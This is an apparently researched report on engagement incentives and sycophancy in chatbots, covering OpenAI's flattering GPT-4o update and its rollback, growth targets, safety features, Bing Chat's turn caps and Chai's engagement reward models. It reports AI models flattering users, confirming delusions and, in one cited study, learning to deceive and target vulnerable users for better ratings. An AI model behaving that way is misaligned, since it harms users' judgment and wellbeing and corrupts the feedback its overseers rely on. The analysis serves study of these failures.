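Later work suggests that this preference is real but uneven. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to score how agreeable responses were in three sets of human preference data. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two models' answers, the preferred response was more agreeable 28.4% of the time and less agreeable 19.8% of the time. The rest were ties. The gap was only 8.6 percentage points, and much of the preference for agreement was in cases where the user was right. But when users made moral or interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, the gap was 23.4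 points in Chatbot Arena and slightly negative, at −2.3 points, in a dataset built from annotators in five countries to study diverse values.

ChatGPT's thumbs ratings probably resemble the Arena votes more than the annotators' judgments, because they also come from ordinary users reacting to answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found some support for OpenAI's suspicion about memory. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points.

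### User approval counted twice

OpenAI used users' approval both to train HH and to decide whether to release it. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were part of the new reward signal and were also among the A/B test's metrics. If training teaches a model to please people by being less candid, a test that measures whether people are pleased will show the mistake as an improvement. Choosing among several candidates makes this worse, because the version that pleases users most is the most likely to be chosen.

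Averages can also hide what happens to a small group. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports that language models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate or deceive them for better ratings. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A release test that averaged ratings over all users would count the manipulated 2% as satisfied. There is no evidence that HH targeted people in this way, but the experiment, published five months before the update, shows why thumbs ratings are a poor check on a model trained to earn them.

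### What the review lacked

OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its deployment process, even though its Model Spec, a published guide to how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. Research teams were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but launch reviews did not yet include that work. The offline evaluations of behaviour "generally looked good" because none was designed to detect sycophancy.

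The blocking safety evaluations mostly concerned malicious users, so they were unlikely to catch HH's typical failure, which involved an ordinary person with a bad idea or a distorted belief. OpenAI did test answers to questions about suicide and health, but a model can handle a direct question about suicide well and still encourage someone's delusion over a long conversation. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's monitoring after release looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

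The expert testers' unease could have filled the gap, but OpenAI had no formal rule for how strong an objection had to be to stop a launch, or who had to answer it. HH would probably also have passed a release rule like Spotify's, because it improved what OpenAI wanted to improve and no guardrail metric covered sycophancy.

### The version that came back

OpenAI told users that the rollback had restored "an earlier version with more balanced behavior". That version, called GG inside the company, dated from late March. Altman admitted on X that more than one recent update had left ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of those updates. Nolan (2025), writing in Fortune during the rollback, also traced the problem to a series of updates.

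OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose the model's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the most extreme version but left a milder form of the same fault. If GG was the control in HH's A/B test, as the existing product normally is, the test compared HH with a model that was already too agreeable. Small losses can build up this way over many launches.

GPT-4o remained the default until August 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalised and three who died. These cases cannot be attributed to HH, which was live for less than a week, and the count doesn't show how many would have happened with a less flattering model.

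### Do people prefer flattering chatbots?

HH differed from GG in several ways, so its success is weak evidence about the effect of flattery alone. Several experiments have since varied flattery while keeping the underlying model the same.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where online readers had judged them in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the readers. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds.

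Participants rated the sycophantic responses 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat, they also said they were 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions. After the same conversations, they were 25% more convinced they were right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. A company that ran this comparison as an A/B test and counted only ratings and returns would choose the sycophantic version, despite its worse effect on how people treat each other.

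The experiment probably exaggerates the trade-off a company faces. The comparison model was hostile. An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), under the same title, reports that the model was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Most people would rather return to a chatbot that approves of them than to one that condemns them. The experiments had no neutral version, partly because participants often read neutral replies as approval. The 13% is also based on what people said they would do after a single conversation, and they may act differently.

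Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, included a neutral chatbot. They gave it no instructions to take sides and used a second step to remove any validating language. In one study, 500 people had short conversations about a personal situation with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. These people tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than those who chose another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

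The same researchers followed 1,364 people for three weeks. They assigned most of them to one of the three chatbots for 12 conversations and the rest to no chatbot. People who used the sycophantic version felt increasingly understood by it. They were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The difference was small, and they spent no less time with other people. The study offers little evidence about whether people would return voluntarily, because participants were paid to complete the sessions. Dropout did not differ significantly between the groups.

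The main evidence on the other side is Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They gave 1,510 people economic and social decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Before some decisions, participants talked for a few minutes with either an ordinary chatbot or one prompted to be more sycophantic. Of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised, 62% supported what the person was inclined to do, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one.

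People liked the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less. They rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for it again, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. The researchers carried out one such choice for a random 1% of participants, so the request could have real consequences. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models and found no trend towards more sycophancy since 2024. They conclude that companies may already have reached the level of agreement users want.

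These results are compatible. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with one that didn't flatter, in conversations about personal problems. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a somewhat flattering chatbot with a very flattering one, in decision problems that the researchers had set. People may want some validation, and more of it when they talk about their own lives, but dislike an excess. On that reading, a company that tests one small step at a time would have a reason to add flattery up to the level users like most, which would not be the level that is best for their judgment.

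Ratings from real use are consistent with the personal-advice experiments. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined feedback on Claude.ai, the chatbot of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, and looked for conversations that could leave people less in control of their beliefs or actions in ways they would regret. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for this. These conversations were a small share of the total, and users may have liked them for other reasons.

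None of these studies measured whether people chose to return to a more flattering chatbot over a period of weeks. OpenAI's A/B test measured whether users returned, but the public evidence for the result consists of four employees' accounts, and the test did not isolate the effect of flattery. The evidence that sycophancy raises ratings is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that it raises long-term use.

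### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's most important promise in the postmortem was to block launches on the basis of "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests looked good. It had faced this conflict when deciding whether to release HH. OpenAI also promised to formally treat behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, as reasons to stop a launch, and to require explicit approval of a model's behaviour for each launch.

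The company made several supporting promises:

- to add sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process
- to give more weight to spot checks and interactive testing
- to improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and check more closely whether models follow the Model Spec
- to try some models first with volunteers in an "alpha" phase
- to announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

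The first statement had also promised more choice of personality and a change in how OpenAI used feedback, to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That would help with answers that please people at first but disappoint them later. It would do less for someone who remains satisfied with a chatbot that supports a delusion. A company could also easily end up measuring long-term satisfaction by whether people return.

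The promise to block launches on qualitative grounds addresses the problem more directly, since it means testers' concerns can outweigh good metrics. But OpenAI did not specify in its postmortem who would decide or how serious a concern had to be. Whether the promise held depends on OpenAI's subsequent approval process, which a later section covers.

### A missing test or a cultural failure?

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI mainly learned that it urgently needed tests for sycophancy. There are good reasons to see the episode as a gap in measurement. Staff were already working on those tests. The company reversed the launch within days, though this did some damage to its reputation, and published a fairly candid account. No one has produced evidence that managers expected HH to harm people and released it anyway to increase usage.

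Companies also have good reason to distrust a vibe check. They adopted A/B tests because experienced people are so often wrong about which changes will work. If the expert testers had objected to most earlier updates that turned out well, OpenAI would have been sensible to ignore them in April, but neither account gives their track record. A sycophancy score would have turned their impression into a number that OpenAI could weigh against the A/B result.

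OpenAI already had evaluations for hallucination and deception, but it wrote in its postmortem that it used them more to track overall progress than to block launches. A sycophancy evaluation used the same way might have shown that HH was worse than GG without stopping the release. OpenAI would also have had to prioritize sycophancy enough to let a bad result block a launch.

OpenAI lacked a sycophancy test, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI had a written principle against the behaviour, its staff had warned about training on user signals, and from March 2025 Altman received emails from people who believed that ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. Two years earlier, the company had built tools to measure whether users returned each day. A company can't build every test at once, but the order in which it builds them reflects what its managers ask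 about.

OpenAI's decision to restore GG is harder to attribute to ignorance, because by then the company knew what the fault was. It still had practical reasons for choosing GG, which was already tested, quick to restore and less extreme than HH. An older model would also have been worse at mathematics and coding. Even so, OpenAI judged that keeping those abilities justified restoring a chatbot that its own chief executive considered too sycophantic.

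The evidence is consistent with a measurement failure that OpenAI's habits made likely, but it does not support the stronger charge that the company deliberately traded safety for engagement. Internal records could change that judgment. In June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on subjects including sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Those records could show how much HH increased users' daily returns and what the people who approved it had read about the testers' objections.

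## ChatGPT's safer models and its usage goals after the rollback

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model with GPT-5, which flattered people less. Around the same time, the company added reminders to take breaks and changed how ChatGPT handled conversations with people in distress. By October, managers were telling staff that daily use had to rise. Over the following year, OpenAI kept some of its protective changes and reversed others, usually without publishing its evidence.

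### Break reminders

OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) three days before releasing GPT-5. It wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for, and that less time in the product was often a sign of success. It also tracked whether people came back daily, weekly or monthly.

That day, 4 August, ChatGPT began interrupting long sessions with a pop-up that said users had been chatting a while and asked whether this was a good time for a break. The two buttons read "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", and neither was an option to end the session. OpenAI promised to keep adjusting the reminders so they felt natural. It did not say how long a session had to be to trigger one, or whether people who saw one stopped chatting.

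A goal based on daily visits gives a company little reason to weaken or remove a reminder like this. Someone who chats for five hours and someone who asks a single question each count as one active user that day. If a reminder cuts the five hours to three and the person comes back the next day, the count doesn't change. The invented reminder in the earlier example lowered active days, but OpenAI has not said publicly whether the real one does.

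Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in November 2025 that ChatGPT was still encouraging breaks. It is unclear whether the reminders have continued since then. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), a running list of product changes, has no entry on removing them, but it has none on introducing them either. There is no public evidence that OpenAI based any decision about the reminders on a usage metric.

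### A less validating default, then a warmer one

GPT-5 validated users less than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking. Outside testers thought it was safer. In October 2025, the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared the two models and found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the condition instead of just recommending a crisis line. But it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found that GPT-5 did significantly better in simulated crises but still faltered when people described feeling addicted to chatbots.

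Some users called the new model cold and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI responded within days, putting GPT-4o back in the model menu for paying subscribers on 12 August. Because users had found GPT-5 too reserved and professional, on 15 August OpenAI made its default personality warmer by adding small acknowledgements such as "Good question".

OpenAI said its internal evaluations showed no increase in sycophancy after the change. It defined sycophancy as "excessive flattery that can feel insincere". An evaluation based on that definition could miss agreement that feels sincere but confirms a false belief.

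OpenAI kept adjusting the tone for months, as its release notes record:

| Date | Change | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 is more conversational, and users can choose from more personalities, including Friendly, Candid and Quirky | Easier for people to get the tone they prefer |
| 19 December 2025 | Users can turn warmth and enthusiasm up or down | None |
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant, the fast model, is more conversational by default | Smoother, more natural exchanges |
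| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant is more measured and grounded | Better style and quality |
| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant uses fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" | Better tone in follow-ups |

OpenAI cited no usage figure for any of these changes. The March change is hard to explain as a pursuit of engagement, because teasers are an obvious way to get someone to send another message. Even if OpenAI found that teasers annoyed people, a company that wanted only more messages would have had a reason to keep them.

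OpenAI launched four selectable personalities alongside GPT-5, so they were not a concession to the complaints, at least at first. They let someone who dislikes the default change it without OpenAI changing it for everybody. They also let a person who is sliding into a delusion choose the friendliest voice and turn up its enthusiasm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interpret the settings as a way to keep people coming back, but they cite no test result.

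### Code Orange

In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four employees with access to the company's Slack described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Turley wrote that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo of goals, including raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

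OpenAI had declared a "code orange" over sycophancy that spring. The Wall Street Journal reported this in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, which Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*.

The effect of such a goal on a safety feature depends on how many people the feature reaches. If W people use ChatGPT in a week and the average one is active on d days, then on a typical day

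daily active users = W × d / 7

If d is 3.0, as in the earlier example, OpenAI could meet the goal by attracting 5% more weekly users or by getting the same people to use ChatGPT 3.15 days a week. The hypothetical break reminder, which lowered active days by 0.8%, would cancel about a sixth of the planned gain. A manager responsible for the 5% increase would have a reason to resist the reminder, even if they had no objection to safety features.

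Protecting a small group would reduce daily use much less. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If all of them used it every day while everyone else averaged three days a week, they would make up about 0.35% of daily users. Losing all of them would erase only a fourteenth of the gain OpenAI wanted. Because the group is so small, a manager watching daily active users would also hardly notice if its members came to harm.

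Some mental health professionals think the group at risk is larger, and told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that 5 to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. If a protection made 5% of users visit half as often, daily active users would fall by 2.5%, which is half the goal.

By this arithmetic, a growth target should put the most pressure on choices that affect every user, such as the default tone. The change in GPT-5's tone fits that, although OpenAI made the model warmer two months before Code Orange. The memo shows what managers wanted, but nobody has produced evidence that staff weakened a particular safeguard to reach the 5% target. In the same month, OpenAI updated GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress.

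### Code red and "user signals"

On 1 December 2025, Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that he called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and delayed other projects, including advertising and autonomous agents. Fortune (2025) reported that he told staff it was "a critical time for ChatGPT". Google's Gemini 3 had just overtaken OpenAI's models on LM Arena, the public ranking formerly called Chatbot Arena.

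According to the Journal, Altman's first priority in the memo was to improve the model through "better use of user signals". As an example, he said OpenAI should be at the top of LM Arena. Such signals had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, and LM Arena's voters also tend to prefer agreeable answers.

The Journal article describes some test results without giving figures. OpenAI anonymously entered an early version of GPT-4o that was trained heavily on user signals in LM Arena, and it did far better than expected. Training on these signals also raised daily active users, according to the company's internal dashboards. A person who had worked on the model called the effect "not a small, statistically significant bump, but like a 'wow' bump".

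This is more relevant to a usage goal than the published studies of flattery because it concerns whether people came back rather than how they rated an answer. But it is one anonymous person's description, and a dashboard total can also rise because of publicity or a new feature. Together with the four employees' account of HH, the April 2025 update, the description makes it likely that training on user approval raised daily use, though how much of the increase came from flattery is unknown.

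OpenAI replied that balancing user feedback against expert review, safety systems and extensive testing lets it make ChatGPT warmer "without it becoming overly agreeable". It also said it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful. Altman evidently believed the company could now have the gain in usage without the worst of the harm. That is possible, since how much weight user feedback gets in training matters as well as whether it is used, but OpenAI did not disclose the weight.

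### The model router

GPT-5 came with a router, software that decided whether to answer each question with a fast model or with a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem before replying. The router led more people to use reasoning models. Altman said in August 2025, in a post that Willison (2025) quotes, that the share of free users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%.

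Until 3 October 2025, OpenAI also used the router for safety, sending the parts of conversations that showed acute distress to reasoning models. According to OpenAI, an update had then made GPT-5 Instant just as good as the reasoning model at these conversations, so ChatGPT would use Instant to give help sooner. ChatGPT would still switch the sensitive part of a conversation to Instant if the user had picked a different non-reasoning model. A quick answer benefits a person in crisis, but the release notes include no scores to support the claim of equal quality. There is no evidence that a usage metric played a part in the change.

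On 11 December, ten days after the code red memo, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on its free plan and cheap Go plan to reasoning models. OpenAI said the change was "to maximize choice". These users would get the fast GPT-5.2 Instant by default and could select reasoning from a menu.

The Decoder gave another explanation. A source familiar with the situation said that the router had hurt the number of daily active users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer a complex question. The report also noted that reasoning models cost OpenAI more to run. OpenAI itself cited feedback on what free and Go users preferred.

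User choice alone is a weak explanation. OpenAI could have kept the router and added a switch to turn it off, which paying users had by June 2026. Before GPT-5, when free users had to choose reasoning themselves, fewer than 1% did so on a given day. The explanation based on daily active users is plausible, but it comes from one anonymous source, with no published figure to support it. Lower costs and faster answers would have favoured the same decision.

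OpenAI's later conduct makes the account somewhat more credible, because the company openly used experiments to decide how much reasoning people got. In January 2026 it reduced the thinking time of GPT-5.2's reasoning version at the standard setting because it had "observed users prefer faster responses". It made a further cut in February "based on testing". OpenAI said such adjustments came from continuing experiments on quality and speed, but it didn't name the metrics.

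The December change probably removed little protection for people in acute distress, because OpenAI had already moved their conversations to the fast model. It may have mattered more for people without obvious distress, such as someone asking whether his new mathematical theory was real. A model that spends longer on the theory might be more likely to find any error in it.

### Adult mode

Adult mode would have removed one of ChatGPT's protections, its ban on erotic conversation. Fortune (2025) reported that when a podcast host asked Altman in August 2025 for an example of a product that could "juice growth or revenue" but conflict with OpenAI's mission, he replied that the company hadn't put a "sexbot avatar" in ChatGPT. On 14 October he announced that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations from December.

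Altman presented this as part of a wider relaxation. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Yet Again* (2026), he wrote that restrictions meant to protect people with mental health problems had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many others. He thought OpenAI could now safely relax most of the restrictions.

The company missed the December date and postponed the feature again in March 2026, saying it had higher-priority upgrades to work on. The Wall Street Journal reported stronger objections inside the company. According to the summary in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues*, advisers warned of compulsive use and emotional dependence, and the software for detecting minors had a 12% error rate.

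On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved adult mode indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the retreat to pushback from those three groups. OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list no adult mode between 25 March and early September, or in the October entries.

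No usage metric appears in any account of this decision. People's objections prevailed over a feature that could well have raised usage, unlike the testers' objections to HH. This decision was easier, though, because investors were among the objectors, the age-detection problem had been quantified, and there was no public sign of a favourable A/B test to overrule.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, two weeks after announcing the decision. OpenAI (2026) said it had restored the model the previous August because some subscribers needed more time to move tasks such as generating creative ideas elsewhere. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers kept GPT-4o in their custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, and developers could still use it through OpenAI's API.

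OpenAI said it was removing GPT-4o because few people used it. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* quotes the company as saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Of the model and feature changes described here, this is the only one for which OpenAI itself published a usage figure. The company did not cite safety as the reason, although families had by then sued it over the model's effects.

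The 0.1% figure understates demand because only paying customers could choose GPT-4o. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the option. With hundreds of millions of people using ChatGPT every day, 0.1% is hundreds of thousands of people, some of them strongly attached to the model. But that was far too few to affect a growth target much, especially if most of them moved to a newer model set to a warmer tone. In this case, a usage metric favoured removing the flattering model because OpenAI had made another model the default six months earlier.

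### Does a return show that ChatGPT is useful?

OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement" and argues that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful. This is often true. Someone who got a clear explanation of a lab result will probably bring the next one to ChatGPT too, and a chatbot that nobody returned to is unlikely to be helping people.

In its August 2025 statement, OpenAI also made the financial argument that people whom ChatGPT helps will subscribe for the long term. Subscribers on a flat fee pay the same however many messages they send, and each answer costs OpenAI money, so the company gains little by prolonging a conversation. Advertising weakens this argument because more conversation gives OpenAI more places to show advertisements. On 9 February 2026 it began testing them for free and Go users in the United States, and in August it announced unlimited text chats for the same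 two groups. OpenAI said that advertising did not influence ChatGPT's answers. During the test, it also kept advertisements out of chats about mental health and away from users it believed to be under 18.

A study that OpenAI helped to run provided evidence against treating more use as better. In autumn 2024, its safety researchers and a team at MIT recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month, and also analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 users. They wanted to know whether ChatGPT's humanlike voice mode affected people's emotional well-being, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it made no difference. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Their conversations also had more emotional content, and sometimes included pet names or discussions of AI consciousness.

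The link between heavy use and poor outcomes doesn't show that one caused the other, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to heavy or light use. Loneliness may have led people to talk to ChatGPT more, or an event such as losing a job may have caused both.

The finding also concerns how much people used ChatGPT, not how often they returned. Everyone in the month-long study was supposed to use it daily, so light and heavy users could have returned on the same number of days. If long use does cause harm, counting daily active users is a poor way to detect it. The study took place before the GPT-4o updates of spring 2025, so it can't show how those versions affected people.

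OpenAI could test its defence with data that it has or could easily collect. It could ask a random sample of people, after a conversation, whether they got what they came for and whether they wished they had spent less time on it. If returning to ChatGPT is a sign that it is useful, people who got what they came for should return more often than people who didn't, and people who regretted the time should return less. The company could also publish which users account for a rise in daily use, since an increase among people who bring an occasional task is different from one among people who already chat for hours or show signs of attachment.

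A randomised test would be more convincing. OpenAI could give one group earlier and firmer break reminders for six months, keep a holdout group without them, and measure loneliness and dependence as well as returns. If the reminded group returned less often and was worse off, the lost visits had probably been useful. If it returned less often but was no worse off, the return rate had included visits that did people no good.

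Such a test needn't be large by OpenAI's standards. The company would need about 6,300 completed surveys per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations on a well-being scale. If the 981 people in the MIT study were split into two equal groups, the difference would have to be more than three times as large to give the same chance of detection.

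## Limits on conversation at Bing Chat and companion apps

Users can dismiss ChatGPT's break reminder with one click, but they could not dismiss the limit Microsoft set on Bing Chat, the chatbot in its search engine. In February 2023, Microsoft began ending every conversation after five exchanges, then raised the limit in steps. Some companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends, romantic partners or fictional characters, have also restricted conversation. Replika ended erotic role-play in 2023 and partly restored it within two months. Character.AI has barred under-18s from open-ended chat since November 2025.

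### Bing Chat's turn caps

Microsoft opened Bing Chat to a limited group of testers on 7 February 2023. Journalists and researchers soon got it to become "emotional" and reveal internal information, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023). In a two-hour conversation that the New York Times published, the chatbot told the columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

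Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that chats of 15 or more questions could become repetitive or stray from the tone it had designed. It suggested that this happened because a very long chat could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Because the software sent recent conversation history to the model with each new prompt, a strange exchange could also affect the replies that followed.

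On 17 February, Microsoft limited people to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, users had to start a new topic, which cleared the history. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, the vast majority of people found their answers within five turns, and about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages.

Microsoft then relaxed the limits seven times in less than four months.

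| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day | Reason Microsoft gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 | Long chats confused the model |
| The following week | 6 | 60 | Users wanted longer chats |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 | None |
| 4 March | 8 | 100 | None |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 | "Steady progress with quality of experience" |
| Mid-March | 15 | 150 | None |
| Spring | 20 | 200 | A weekend test looked to be working well |
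| 1 June | 30 | 300 | None |

Microsoft first raised Bing's chat limits after a backlash on social media, which Windows Central described in *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. In *The new Bing and Edge*, Microsoft wrote that it had acted on "a handful of cases" and that many users wanted longer chats back so they could search more effectively. It promised to restore them responsibly.

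Executives announced most of the later changes in brief Twitter posts. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, introduced the daily limit of 100 turns with the word "Enjoy!" (Neowin, *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update*, 2023). He also confirmed the increase to eight turns per session (Neowin, *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session*, 2023). Another executive, Yusuf Mehdi, made the remark about "quality of experience" in a post that Digital Trends (2023) reproduced. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* reports the weekend test and attributes the verdict to Michael Schechter, a Microsoft vice-president.

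Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* covers the increase to 15 turns, which came about a month after the first cap. The new limit again allowed conversations of the length at which Microsoft had first reported trouble, so it protected users only if the model had improved.

Microsoft's *The new Bing* (April 2023), an account of its safety work, lists the turn limit among the company's protections and describes new metrics for harmful content, unsupported answers and jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's rules). To measure harmful content, one AI system played the user in simulated conversations with Bing, and OpenAI's GPT-4 labelled the results. Experts refined the labelling instructions until GPT-4 largely agreed with human labellers. Microsoft says it updated its measurements whenever the product changed. But there is no public record of a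 score that Bing Chat had to reach before Microsoft could raise the limit, and the executives' posts don't mention one.

A weekend could have been long enough for a serious test. Suppose Microsoft examined n chats of 16 to 20 turns and found no hostile replies. If the true share of such chats with a hostile reply is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. With 30,000 clean chats, the company could be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 10,000. Bing had recently reached 100 million daily users when the cap rose to ten turns, according to Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing*, so finding 30,000 long chats should have been feasible. Microsoft did not disclose how many it examined or what it counted as working well.

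There is still a good case that Microsoft was right to relax the cap. Five turns was a third of the length at which it had reported problems, and the limit cut off people planning holidays as well as people provoking the chatbot. By early March, Microsoft had also addressed one of the two causes it had identified, by changing the system to help the model distinguish the user's words from search results and its own replies. gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns* took the increase to eight turns as a sign that the fix was working. Raising the cap in small steps also gave Microsoft chances to stop if the problems returned.

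If a company limits chat length because the model becomes incoherent in long chats, a better model removes the reason for the limit. That argument doesn't apply to a limit meant to prevent dependence, because people may grow more attached to a chatbot that stays coherent and charming for hours.

### How Chai made conversations longer

Chai Research says its companion app had millions of daily users in 2023. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained a system to choose replies that would keep people talking and bring them back.

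The chatbot used GPT-J, an open language model with six billion parameters. Chai trained it further on novels because ordinary dialogue data had made it bland. At each turn, the chatbot wrote four possible replies, and a smaller model, called a reward model, scored them. The app showed the user the reply with the highest score. Selecting replies this way left the chatbot's parameters unchanged, unlike the reinforcement learning OpenAI used for GPT-4o.

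The reward model estimated

R = P(y = 1 | the reply and the conversation so far)

where y is 1 if the reply was "engaging" and 0 otherwise. Paying people to label millions of replies would have been expensive, so Chai derived the labels from what users did:

- Continuation: y is 1 if the user sent at least K more messages after the reply. The tests used values of K from one to eight.
- Retry: y is 1 if the user did not ask the app to write a different reply.
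- Rating: y is 1 if the user gave the reply at least a chosen number of stars, out of four.

Under the continuation label, a good ending to a conversation counts as a failure. Suppose a teenager writes at midnight that she has school in the morning. The chatbot's reply gets a 0 if it wishes her good night and she leaves, but it can get a 1 if it begs her to stay and she sends two more messages.

Choosing the best of several replies can also make a rare kind of reply common. Suppose one in ten of the chatbot's draft replies begs the user to stay, and the reward model always scores those highest. With four drafts per turn, the user would see such a reply in about 34% of turns (1 − 0.9⁴). With 16 drafts, which Chai also tried, the share would be 81%. The one-in-ten rate is invented, and the paper doesn't report whether its chatbot begged people to stay.

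Chai tested each reward model in two stages. First it randomly assigned new and existing users to the chatbot with or without the reward model, then compared the average length of their conversations over about 12 hours. If a reward model beat the previous best, Chai ran a second test on new users, with at least 10,000 in each group, and tracked for 30 days whether they came back. As with GPT-4o, the company judged the system partly by the behaviour it had trained the system to produce.

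One 30-day test compared three reward models with the plain chatbot.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative gains. If 10% of users came back on day 30 without a reward model, about 13% would come back with the best one. The paper's retention figures have margins of about 4.5 percentage points either way, so the second and third models may have retained users equally well.

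The model that lengthened conversations most had the lowest user retention of the three. Avoiding replies that users disliked improved retention more, although it barely lengthened their chats. This gives some support to OpenAI's argument that people return to a product because they find it good. It also means a company could shorten conversations without necessarily losing the same proportion of returning users.

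Conversations lengthened more in other tests, by 51% with a reward model trained on 12 million examples and by 54% when a reward model was combined with a differently trained version of GPT-J. The paper's abstract puts the gain at "up to 70%", but no result in its tables is that high, and the text has placeholders where some figures should be. The exact numbers are therefore somewhat uncertain, though the repeated randomised tests leave little doubt that the method increased use.

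Chai also found that delaying each reply by one second shortened conversations by 3%, and a two-second delay by 6%. Companion app users evidently react to small inconveniences, so a safety feature that interrupts them could easily lower usage. The result makes it more plausible that ChatGPT's slow reasoning models reduced daily use, as an anonymous source claimed.

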